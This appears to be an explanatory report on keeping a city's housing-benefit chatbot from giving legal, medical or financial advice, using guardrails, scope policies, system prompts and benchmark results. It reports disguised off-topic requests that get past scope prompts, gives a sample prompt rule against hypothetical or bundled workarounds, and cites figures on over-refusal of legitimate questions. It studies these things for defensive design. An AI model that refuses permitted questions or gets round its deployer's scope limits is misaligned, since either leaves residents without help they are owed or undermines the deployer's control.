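# Layered defences against out-of-scope advice from language models: model customisation, guardrails and user warnings

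## Out-of-scope advice and the three layers of defence

Organisations use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for narrow jobs such as explaining an airline's baggage rules, scheduling medical appointments or helping residents with a council form. But a model that explains baggage rules can also answer questions about a rash or a will, and users will eventually ask them. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system, as distinct from the *developer* that trained the model. *Out-of-scope advice* is advice that the deployer does not intend the system to give, whether or not the model could give it well.

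Deployers commonly combine three layers of defence against out-of-scope advice. *Model customisation* changes what the model tends to answer, through instructions, supplied documents or further training. A *guardrail* is a separate check on the user's message or the model's answer that can block, replace or redirect it. A *user warning* is any message intended to make the user more careful. It may be a *disclaimer* stating the system's limits ("this is not medical advice"), a *referral* to a particular kind of human help, such as a doctor or lawyer, or a prompt in the interface, such as a box to tick before the answer appears.

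### How it differs from harmful content

Out-of-scope advice usually starts with an innocent request, whereas much research on the safety of language models deals with content that would be harmful coming from any system, such as help with making a weapon. Pharmacists answer questions every day about how much ibuprofen to take for a fever. The problem arises when a city's benefits chatbot answers one, because nobody gave it medical sources or tested its medical answers, and the person asking may take the reply as the city's own. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, treat this last point as the distinguishing feature of a class of systems whose users reasonably assume that the information is given on the organisation's behalf.

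*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) defines *operational safety* as the ability of a model with a specific purpose to accept queries that fit that purpose and refuse the rest. Such a model should answer only some of the queries open to a general assistant, and the paper argues that the risk comes from crossing the organisation's boundary, whatever the content. It also makes the stronger claim that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has already lost control and may fail when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it. The benchmark measures whether models refuse unrelated exam questions, and a model that wrongly answers an algebra question may still refuse one about eviction law.

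Advice can be out of scope even when it is on topic. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, count a message as off-topic when it has nothing to do with the domain or scope in the deployer's instructions. One of their examples is a healthcare-policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. They note that such messages may be benign and still carry compliance risks, including accidental medical or legal advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system whose out-of-scope advice would be on topic. Their g-AMIE, an experimental Google system, interviews patients about their symptoms but must not give them individualised medical advice, defined as a diagnosis or management recommendation tailored to that patient, because a licensed professional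 has to be accountable for it. The system can still produce such advice for a supervising physician. After the interview it drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and across 60 simulated scenarios its proposals were better than those of two groups of clinicians working under the same restriction.

### A housing-benefit assistant

The running example is a city's assistant for questions about housing benefit, such as who qualifies, which documents to send and when the money arrives. It receives 100,000 questions a month, and 2,000 of them ask for personal legal or medical advice. These figures are illustrative. A close real counterpart is GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, which is now part of the GOV.UK app according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. For scale, the same article reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a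 day. GOV.UK Chat does not answer outside government guidance, and its team accepts in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) that some questions will therefore always go unanswered.

Two of the 2,000 requests will serve as recurring examples. One resident writes, "My daughter is four and has a fever. How much paracetamol can I give her?" This request is far from the assistant's subject and shares almost no words with questions about benefits. Another writes, "My landlord will drop the eviction case if I move out by the 30th. Should I sign?" This one is close to the subject and shares its vocabulary with thousands of legitimate questions. The assistant could properly answer a related question about what happens to the benefit after a move. The line between information and advice falls somewhere between that question and whether to sign, which is a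 legal judgement about one person's case.

### The path of a message

A user warning may take effect before the resident with the eviction settlement sends the question. If a notice above the text box states that the assistant covers only housing benefit, some people in this position will close the window and call a lawyer.

The message then reaches the input check, a guardrail that runs before the model produces anything. The detector that Chua and colleagues built takes the deployer's instructions and the user's message together and scores how likely the message is to be off-topic, from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold that the deployer sets, the system sends a prepared reply and does not need to pass the message to the model. The paracetamol question should score high, but the eviction question may well score low because it is about housing.

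If the message passes, the system sends it to the model after the *system prompt*, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. Many systems also retrieve and attach relevant documents. Customisation acts at this stage. A well-customised model might explain how a move affects the benefit, decline to judge the settlement and name the local legal-aid office, while a badly customised one might tell the resident to sign.

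Next, an output guardrail checks the model's answer. Each guardrail in GOV.UK Chat is a further call to a language model, and the system checks that model's response against set rules (*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, developer documentation). The team's decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains that the team added an output check because red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults, had revealed problems that the developers did not believe they could solve by rewriting the prompt. An output check can also catch problems that no input check could, such as when a legitimate question about benefit payments draws an answer ending in "so you should refuse the landlord's offer". It can remove part of a reply instead of blocking all of it. The guardrail in g-AMIE, for example, examines every response and can remove individualised advice.

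Advice that gets past the first two layers appears on the screen, perhaps with a disclaimer or a link to a lawyer, and the resident decides what to do with it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer needs checking, checking it, and acting on it. Any of these can happen without the others. *Over-reliance* is following the system's advice when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong.

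People can still make poor decisions when a model gives good answers. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, three language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used those models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

Customisation and guardrails change the text that reaches the user, while warnings leave the advice as it is and can change only what the user does with it. Blanchard and colleagues draw the same division between system-side and user-side responses and point out that the two act at different moments. If the output check removes "you should sign", the resident never sees it, so it doesn't matter how hurried or trusting they are, whereas a disclaimer under the same words works only if the resident heeds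 it. A referral can be part of either kind of response. If a customised model writes "please call legal aid" in place of the advice, customisation has kept the advice off the screen, and the referral affects only where the resident turns next.

Real systems can have more stages. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report from the American research organisation MITRE, divide the path into six phases. The city's assistant lacks two of these, which are matching high-stakes questions to answers that staff approved in advance and human review of the model's output. Their sample plan against bad advice puts a safeguard at every phase, from rejecting all requests for advice on a given topic to a follow-up discussion that helps users judge whether an answer applies to them. They sometimes paired a safeguard with a risk because they could explain how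 it might help, without evidence that it did, so the plan is more useful as a checklist than as proof that the safeguards work. They also warn that users may ignore disclaimers and that deployers need other strategies alongside them.

### Defence in depth

*Defence in depth* means stacking imperfect safeguards so that the failure of one need not cause harm. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the trench systems of the First World War. Nuclear engineers were using it by 1958, and a 1965 letter to Congress applied it to civilian reactors. The nuclear engineer John Wreathall brought the idea into accident research. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a pub napkin one evening in 1987, and the psychologist James Reason added holes to them. Rob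 Lee later suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) gives the version that became famous, in which each layer of defence is a slice whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally cause an accident, which usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Critics have called this picture simplistic, a charge that Larouzee and Le Coze reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses its own Swiss cheese diagram to explain why AI developers use several safeguards at once.

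The analogy fits the city's assistant with two reservations. The first concerns the disclaimer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for stacking techniques that should each be enough to ensure safety. The input and output checks fit that description, since either could stop the paracetamol answer alone, but a disclaimer cannot stop an answer. In Reason's terms, it is a defence that relies on people, here a member of the public with a sick child and no training. The second reservation is that holes may line up more often than chance would predict. The US health agency AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model* describes this as barriers with a common failure mode. This report uses the term *correlated failure* when two safeguards tend to miss the same requests. Correlated failure can arise from what Reason calls "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers build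 in long before an accident. For example, if the city never decided whether eviction settlements are in scope, the system prompt and both guardrails will all be vague on that point.

### Counting what a safeguard catches

Suppose the city installs an input guardrail and, after a month, has staff label every message by hand. The counts might look like this.

| | Guardrail turned away | Guardrail let through | Total |
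|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Questions within scope | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of out-of-scope requests that the safeguard catches, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The *miss rate* is the share it lets through, which equals one minus recall, here 200 of 2,000, or 10%. A *false refusal* occurs when the safeguard turns away a request that the system should have answered. There are 980 of these, or 1% of the 98,000 legitimate questions. *Precision* is the share of refused messages that were out of scope, here 1,800 of 2,780, or about 65%. The remaining 35% or so were legitimate questions about housing benefit.

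A 1% error rate produces so many wrong refusals because legitimate questions outnumber the others 49 to 1. Precision figures from a laboratory can therefore mislead. Chua and colleagues' best detector reached 99% precision and recall on synthetic data with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic ones. With the same error rates on the city's mix of messages, it would catch 1,980 out-of-scope requests but turn away about 980 legitimate ones, and its precision would drop to about 67%.

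Deployers can usually raise a guardrail's recall by lowering its threshold, but it will then refuse more legitimate questions. If a stricter setting raised the city's recall to 95% and its false-refusal rate to 3%, the guardrail would catch 100 more out-of-scope requests a month and turn away 1,960 more residents with ordinary questions. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 100 requests were about. Either error rate is of little use without the other. In the English-language tests by Lei and colleagues, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters refused 99.9% of plainly unrelated questions, but it also refused about 27% of the questions it should have answered. At that rate the housing assistant would turn away about 26,000 legitimate enquiries a month. Among the six evaluation criteria in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a single criterion covers both answering the query and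 handling out-of-scope questions correctly.

Recall also varies with the kind of request. The largest Qwen model that Lei and colleagues tested refused 99.3% of the unrelated questions in their plain form, but only 28.7% when the researchers reworded them to resemble the assistant's own subject. The resident with the eviction settlement isn't deliberately disguising a question as the researchers did, but the result is still a reason to measure recall separately for requests near the subject and far from it. Average recall over the city's 2,000 requests could look acceptable even if the guardrail missed most of those about evictions.

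All of these measures assume that someone has labelled each request correctly. Lei and colleagues asked three annotators to classify each in-scope test question and kept only those on which all three agreed. This produces clean scores but removes from the in-scope set the questions on which careful readers differ. The city cannot exclude such questions. It has to decide whether the assistant may answer any part of the eviction question before it can count the result as a catch or a miss.

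## Deciding what the system may answer

The city's first task is to write a *scope policy*, a document that sets out what the assistant may answer and what it should do with everything else. The later layers all depend on it, so its wording has to be precise. The rule "The assistant must not give legal advice" is too vague, because two careful staff members could disagree about whether it allows a reply about what eviction settlements usually involve.

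### Information and advice

A common starting point is to separate general information, which is the same for everyone, from advice about one person's case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds organisations that build on the company's Claude models, makes this distinction. Its special requirements for legal, medical and financial advice do not cover explanations of what a law says or how a treatment works, as long as the explanation stops short of "applying it to the individual's circumstances".

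| Field | General information | Advice on one person's case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | What must an eviction notice contain? | Is the notice my landlord sent me valid? |
| Medicine | Why do children need smaller doses than adults? | How much paracetamol can I give my daughter? |
| Finance | How does an index fund work? | Should I move my savings into one? |

A quick test is whether the correct answer depends on who is asking. An index fund works the same way for everybody, but whether to buy one depends on a person's debts and when they will need the money.

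Users can get around the distinction between general information and personal advice by rephrasing. If the assistant turns away the parent with the feverish child, the parent can ask what dose the packet gives for four-year-olds. The question no longer mentions a daughter, but the answer is the same dose for the same child. Nobody calls the leaflet in the packet personal advice, although it serves much the same purpose.

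General facts can also work as advice when they follow a personal question. Suppose the assistant tells the resident with the eviction settlement that tenants who sign usually give up the chance to contest the case. This is a general statement, but most people would read it as "don't sign". A reply that mentioned only the legal costs of losing in court would encourage the resident to sign. Choosing which facts to mention therefore involves a judgement about the case.

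A third difficulty is that the assistant's job is to answer questions about a resident's own household, such as "I work 20 hours a week and have two children. Do I qualify?" Anthropic lists determining someone's eligibility for government benefits as a high-risk use, but exempts applying a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. The assistant could therefore compare the resident's income with a published threshold, but it should not decide whether a partner who stays four nights a week counts as living there. Because the city cannot exclude all personal advice, it has to name the subjects and kinds of judgement that are out of scope.

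Requests for information and requests for advice are even harder to tell apart in a conversation, because a question that looks general may come from someone who has already described their tenancy in detail. A check that reads only the latest message will classify the question as a request for information.

### How published definitions differ

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. One of its 12 hazard categories is "specialized advice" on financial, medical, legal or electoral matters. An answer in this category passes if it is a refusal or contains a disclaimer anywhere in the text, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Annotators ignore whether the advice is correct, so a wrong dose followed by "check with your doctor" can pass, while the right dose without a disclaimer fails. A benefits assistant could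 answer every medical question and pass every time if each answer included a disclaimer. The benchmark is for general-purpose chatbots, and Ghosh and colleagues class specialised advice as a "contextual" hazard, which organisations can leave out where it is not relevant.

Llama Guard 4, a model that Meta trained to classify messages and answers as safe or unsafe, takes its categories from the MLCommons list but defines this one differently. According to NVIDIA's documentation page for the model, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the category covers responses that contain "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", with no exception for disclaimers. If a deployer adjusts a system until it passes AILuminate, Llama Guard may still flag the answers that passed. The definition also does not specify what makes advice specialised, so the city cannot tell from it whether explaining a benefit rule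 counts as legal advice.

Developers' usage policies matter more to a deployer, who can lose access to the model by breaking them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also forbid any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials. The previous wording, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, prohibited the "provision" of such advice and did not mention building tools. Many people took that wording to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* rejected this rumour. The new wording applies more clearly to deployers such as the city. What it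 forbids will vary with local law, which determines which advice requires a licence.

Anthropic defines the restricted advice in more detail. Its legal category includes telling an individual what to do in a specific legal matter, and its medical category includes recommending a dose or interpreting someone's symptoms. In finance, the policy covers personalised recommendations on particular investments and advice on a person's own taxes. A qualified person with the authority to change each such recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI helped to produce it. A chatbot that replies within seconds cannot meet the review requirement unless staff check its answers, so the policy effectively bans the housing assistant from giving live legal and medical advice. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *anthropic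 api usage policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Both companies changed their rules within the same month, so the city has good reason to record which version its own policy follows.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm individual rights, in areas that include healthcare, law, housing and social welfare. It also prohibits misleading claims of expertise in health, law or government services that are meant to deceive. Neither clause would clearly cover a chatbot that tells a tenant to sign a settlement. Google's general terms of service, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), tell users not to rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice.

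The differences are easiest to see with a single answer. Suppose the assistant tells the resident, "Yes, sign it, but check with a lawyer first."

| Source of the definition | Likely verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues (AILuminate) | Acceptable | The answer includes a disclaimer |
| NVIDIA (Llama Guard 4) | Unsafe | The answer contains legal advice |
| OpenAI | Prohibited if local law requires a licence for such advice | No licensed professional took part |
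| Anthropic | Prohibited | No qualified person reviewed the answer first |
| Google | Outside the clauses on decisions and deception | The tenant still makes the decision |

### Writing a rule that the later layers can enforce

The city therefore needs its own definition, at least as strict as its developer's policy. A usable rule names the subject, says what the assistant may and may not do, and specifies the response. The rule on evictions might read:

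> The assistant may explain how moving out, rent arrears or a court order affects housing benefit. It must not say whether to sign, reject or negotiate an agreement, whether a notice is valid, or what a court is likely to decide. When a resident asks for any of these, the assistant answers the part about benefits and refers the resident to the legal-aid office.

A guardrail can check each part of this rule against the text of the message and the reply. It could not check "avoid advice that might harm the resident" this way, because the harm depends on facts outside that text.

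Research on medical answers gives some support for rules about identifiable acts. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked three physicians to rate each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, on a nine-point scale from harmful to essential. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Judges who give a whole answer a single score may agree much less. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which language models acting as judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

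The city can test a draft by having two staff members separately label the same few hundred real messages. Where they disagree on a message, a rule needs a clearer verb or another example.

Even with a precise scope policy, a system can answer permitted questions incorrectly. Stanley and Lettie describe New York City's MyCity chatbot, which contradicted the city's policies on basic topics. Some of its answers could have led people to break the law or left them unaware of their rights. The chatbot was meant to answer these questions, so a stricter rule on outside subjects would not have helped.

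### Four permitted responses

Answering is the simplest response, and it suits questions within the assistant's subject that its documents cover, including personal questions that a published rule can settle.

General information with a referral suits a request that combines something the assistant can explain with a judgement it should not make. The eviction question is the main example, because the assistant can explain how moving would affect the resident's benefit, which a lawyer might not know. The information has to be useful whichever way the resident decides.

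If no part of the request falls within the assistant's subject, the assistant should refuse and refer the user elsewhere. The paracetamol question is one such request, and a pharmacist can answer it in a minute. A referral gives the parent more to act on than a disclaimer does. On the five-point scale in *Multimedia Appendix*, a supplement to a study of medical answers from language models, a general statement such as "I am not a medical professional" is at level 2, and advice to see a professional if symptoms last or worsen is at level 3.

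The fourth response, sending the user to emergency help, takes priority over the others whenever a message describes an immediate danger. Consumer Reports' *Principle 5*, from its standards for AI products in finance, similarly calls for escalation in tiers as a user's urgency or distress increases. But deciding that symptoms amount to an emergency is a form of triage, which Anthropic counts as medical advice. The city can avoid most of this problem with a fixed list of triggers written by clinicians, such as a person who will not wake or a child who has swallowed medicine. The list should favour sending people for help, since a needless call usually does far less harm than a missed overdose.

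Applied to six requests, the policy gives these results.

| Request to the housing assistant | Response | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I work 20 hours a week and have two children. Do I qualify?" | Answer | The published income rules applied to the stated facts, with a link to the application that staff will decide |
| "If I move out on the 30th, when does my benefit stop?" | Answer | The rule on moves and how to report a new address |
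| "My landlord will drop the eviction case if I move out by the 30th. Should I sign?" | General information with a referral | The effect of a move on the benefit, no view on signing, and how to reach legal aid before the 30th |
| "My back payment has arrived. Which fund should I invest it in?" | General information with a referral | How savings affect the benefit, and the contact details of a free money-advice service |
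| "My daughter is four and has a fever. How much paracetamol can I give her?" | Refuse with a referral | No dose, and directions to a pharmacist or health advice line |
| "My son has just drunk a whole bottle of paracetamol. Can I move my benefit interview?" | Send to emergency help | The emergency number first, with the interview left until later |

The last request would probably pass a check for off-topic messages, because the parent asks about a benefit interview. The emergency triggers therefore have to run on every message, including those within scope. A blanket refusal of the investment question would stop the assistant from warning that a large sum in savings may reduce the benefit, even though that warning is within its scope.

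### How often medical answers could cause severe harm

Whether a system should refuse by default depends partly on how good its answer would have been. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, gives the most detailed figures for medicine. It uses 100 cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist about a patient. It also includes 1,000 variants that change details which should not affect the recommendations. Each case lists possible actions with physicians' ratings. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate action and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the possible harm as severe.

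Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Across the systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of a necessary test, treatment or follow-up.

These percentages measure what could happen if someone followed the recommendations as complete advice, not how many patients would suffer harm. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The questions also came from doctors with access to the patient's record. For questions from patients, *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot responses were unsafe. Neither range predicts how the city's assistant would perform, because it consults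 housing documents instead of medical ones.

The high share of omissions matters for the design of the safeguards because an output guardrail can search a reply for a dose or an instruction to sign, but has nothing to find when a warning is missing. Users also have trouble noticing omissions because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer that people trust looks identical to a complete one. General information with a referral carries this risk. For example, three accurate sentences about fever could reassure a parent who ought to be worried if they omit the signs that a child needs a doctor. Where the city permits partial answers on a serious subject, its policy should therefore list what each answer must include as well as what it must leave out.

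### The argument over refusing

Anthropic favours caution by deployers because it holds that a qualified person should remain accountable for advice that affects someone's health or legal rights. The restriction on g-AMIE follows the same principle, which applies more strongly to a reply given in the city's name.

Wu and colleagues argue that AI advice should be judged against the alternatives as well as by its errors, because many places have too few specialists. For comparison, they scored a hypothetical response that recommended nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. They conclude that doing no harm includes considering the harm of leaving things as they are. Their argument concerns tools for doctors, but it is clearly relevant to a resident who cannot afford a professional.

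Seeing a professional does not guarantee a better answer either. In a randomised study within the same paper, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for these cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources alone, but still scored below leading models working alone. Generalists had originally sent these questions to specialists, so the result is weak evidence of how well a pharmacist would answer a routine question about a child's dose.

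A refusal with a referral is also different from doing nothing, provided that the person follows the referral. Suppose that a share *q* of the people refused reach a professional who gives them safe advice, while the rest do nothing. Let *n* be the risk of severe harm from doing nothing and *a* the risk from following the model's answer. Refusing is safer when

(1 − *q*) × *n* < *a*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *a*/*n*.

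As models improve, a larger share of people must reach help after a referral for refusal to be the safer option. With *n* at 37%, that share must exceed about 34% for the worst system (*a* = 24.6%) and about 92% for the best (*a* = 2.9%).

These thresholds are illustrative. They come from cases hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and they assume that users follow the model's answer completely. For most childhood fevers, the risk of doing nothing is much lower than 37%, a pharmacist is easy to reach, and nobody has tested the assistant's medical answers, so refusing the paracetamol question is the better choice.

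The eviction question is harder. People who receive housing benefit have low incomes, few of them can pay a lawyer, and the legal-aid office may have no free appointment before the 30th. NOHARM has no figures for legal advice, so the city cannot estimate *a* for this request, but *q* may well be low. That is a reason to offer more than a bare refusal, but not to let the model improvise a view on the settlement. The city could ask housing lawyers to write a page on what such agreements usually commit a tenant to and what to check before signing. After adding the page to the assistant's documents and testing the answers, it could let the assistant answer those general questions and leave only the decision about signing to a lawyer.

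## Customising the model to stay within its scope

Once the city has a scope policy, it can change what the model tends to answer in four ways, listed here from least to most expensive. It can write a system prompt, place a reminder next to the resident's question, require the model to answer only from supplied documents, or train the model further. The last three are usually used with a system prompt, so its wording matters even to a deployer who trains a model.

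### A scope prompt for the housing assistant

Developers train their models to follow the system prompt even when a user asks for something else, but nothing in the software enforces it. The prompt only makes some answers likelier than others. For the housing assistant it might read:

> You are the city's housing-benefit assistant. You answer questions about who qualifies for housing benefit, how to apply, which documents to send, when payments arrive, and how a move, savings or a change in income affects them. You may apply a published rule to facts the resident gives you. Do not decide anything that needs judgement, such as whether a partner counts as living in the home; say that staff will decide it. Do not say whether to sign, reject or negotiate an agreement, whether a notice is valid, or what a court is likely to decide. Do not interpret symptoms, give a dose of any medicine or recommend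 an investment. These rules still apply if the resident asks hypothetically, asks for someone else, or includes the request in a question about benefits. If part of a message is about housing benefit, answer that part, then say which part you cannot help with and give the matching contact: the legal-aid office for legal questions, a pharmacist or the health advice line for health questions, or the free money-advice service for money questions. For example, if a resident asks whether to accept a landlord's offer to drop an eviction case in return for moving out, explain how moving affects the benefit, give no view on the offer, and give the legal-aid office's number. If no part of a message is about housing benefit, reply only "I can only help with housing benefit. For this question, please contact" followed by the matching contact. If anyone may be in immediate danger, give the emergency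 number first, whatever else the message asks.

Most of this comes straight from the scope policy. The sentence about hypothetical and bundled requests closes the easiest ways around the rules, and the fixed wording for refusals makes them easy to count in the logs. A model may overlook the emergency instruction, so it is only a backup for the clinicians' list of triggers.

Deployers who ask a language model to draft their system prompt should check the prohibitions first. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, had GPT-4 Turbo write system prompts for assistants in nine fields, including banking, health and law. The prompts averaged five or six instructions about how the conversation should proceed and two or three about permitted subjects, but only one about a forbidden subject.

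The housing prompt is roughly 350 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which developers bill). At 100,000 questions a month, that comes to 35 million tokens, or $35 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Staff time costs more, since the city has to retest the prompt whenever it edits the wording or changes the model.

### How well models keep to a scope prompt

Lei and colleagues built *OffTopicEval* to measure this. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, including a bank helper, a travel-booking bot and a medical scheduler, and ran them on 20 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They tested in English, Chinese and Hindi. In each language, every assistant received 50 in-scope questions, 3,351 off-topic questions, and versions of the off-topic questions disguised to resemble the assistant's own work.

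The benchmark's score combines two rates. Let *A* be the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and let *R* be the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything or by answering everything. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones. *R*, the average of these two refusal rates, is 64.01%, so the score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.8.

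The table gives English results for some of the open-weight models and for three commercial models that Lei and colleagues also tested.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
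| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

Three models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B) had average miss rates of about 12% on plain questions and 83% on disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as about 71%, but that is the number of percentage points by which the models' refusal rate fell when the questions were disguised. Across the 12 open-weight models in the paper's main comparison, the average English miss rates were about 30% on plain questions and 74% on disguised ones.

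A deployer should check how often each model refuses disguised out-of-scope questions and how often it refuses legitimate ones before looking at the score. Mistral scores higher than Qwen-3 because it refuses more disguised questions, but it also refuses far more legitimate ones. Few residents disguise their questions, so Qwen-3 would serve the city better.

The choice of model also matters greatly. Under the same prompts, scores ran from about 24 to more than 97, and the commercial models at the top dated from 2025. But price and size did not reliably predict a model's score. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Claude Opus 4.1, refused only 7.9% of the plain off-topic questions.

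Lei and colleagues also built up their prompts one section at a time. With only the opening description of the assistant, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. This rose to 81% with seven sections, then fell to 71% with all eight. For Llama and two of the other four models, the largest gain came with the fifth section. In the published examples, that section covers attempts to override the rules and off-topic requests bundled into legitimate ones. With longer prompts, Mistral's refusals of disguised questions rose from 7% to 77%, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 91% to 72%.

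Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably help it stay within scope. The researchers compared seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning. Two sizes have a separately trained reasoning version, which refused more plain off-topic questions than the version without reasoning. The other five are single models that can switch reasoning on or off, and all five refused fewer of these questions with it on.

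When a scope prompt fails, the resident gets a fluent answer in the same tone as the others, with no error message. One failure can also make further failures more likely. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 69% of disguised ones. Immediately after answering a disguised question, it refused only 53% of plain ones and 3% of disguised ones. The city therefore needs to test whole conversations as well as single questions.

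### Requests close to the assistant's subject

The exam trivia in OffTopicEval come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as astronomy, accounting and world religions. A housing assistant can recognise a question about planets as out of scope much more easily than one about an eviction settlement, so it could miss residents' legal questions much more often than trivia. The disguised questions are no substitute for residents' questions, because they are deliberately misleading. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a user asks the help feature of a clinical research platform for a diagnosis or a choice of treatment.

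Many such requests combine something the assistant should answer with something it should not. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 47.6% of 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one of the organisation's rules. Chatbots made errors about three times as often on these cases as on cases involving only one rule.

To study the problem in a controlled setting, Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional organisations with 882 rules in total. They put each organisation's full set of rules in a system prompt and wrote 900 requests, each involving at least two rules. For every request, they specified in advance what a correct answer had to include and avoid. They tested nine models, most of them from the first half of 2026.

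On average, the models handled 33.1% of these requests wrongly. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 27.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, at 49.3%. The researchers also tested five of the models on versions of each request that involved only one rule. Error rates on those were only 2.4% to 4.2%, so the models could follow the individual rules but often failed to apply them together. The error rate was hardly higher for longer requests than for shorter ones.

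The eviction question belongs to the group in which the model should answer the permitted part and leave out the rest. Error rates in this group ranged from 13.2% for GPT-5.5 to 46.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In most errors, the model either answered both parts or refused both. The housing assistant might explain the benefit rule and then add that the offer sounds fair, or it might refuse the whole message and leave the resident unaware that moving will stop the payments.

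These rates do not predict errors in ordinary traffic, because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures. When they gave the question-writing model only the raw rules, without their method for finding difficult combinations, two test models erred on 4% of the resulting requests, compared with 32% under the full method. However, the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found, which lowered the measured rates. The team also sent 30 such requests to each of three public chatbots, run for Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong. These results give the city a strong reason to test mixed requests separately, since an assistant that passes a test of each rule may still fail on the eviction question.

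### Reminders placed near the question

The resident's message comes between the system prompt and the model's answer. Lei and colleagues suspected that this weakens the prompt's effect, so they added a short instruction after each user message. One version told the model to set aside the preceding text and return to the system prompt, while the other told it to first reduce the user's question to its simplest form. The table shows the English scores.

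| Model | No reminder | Return to the system prompt | Simplify the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 70.3 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
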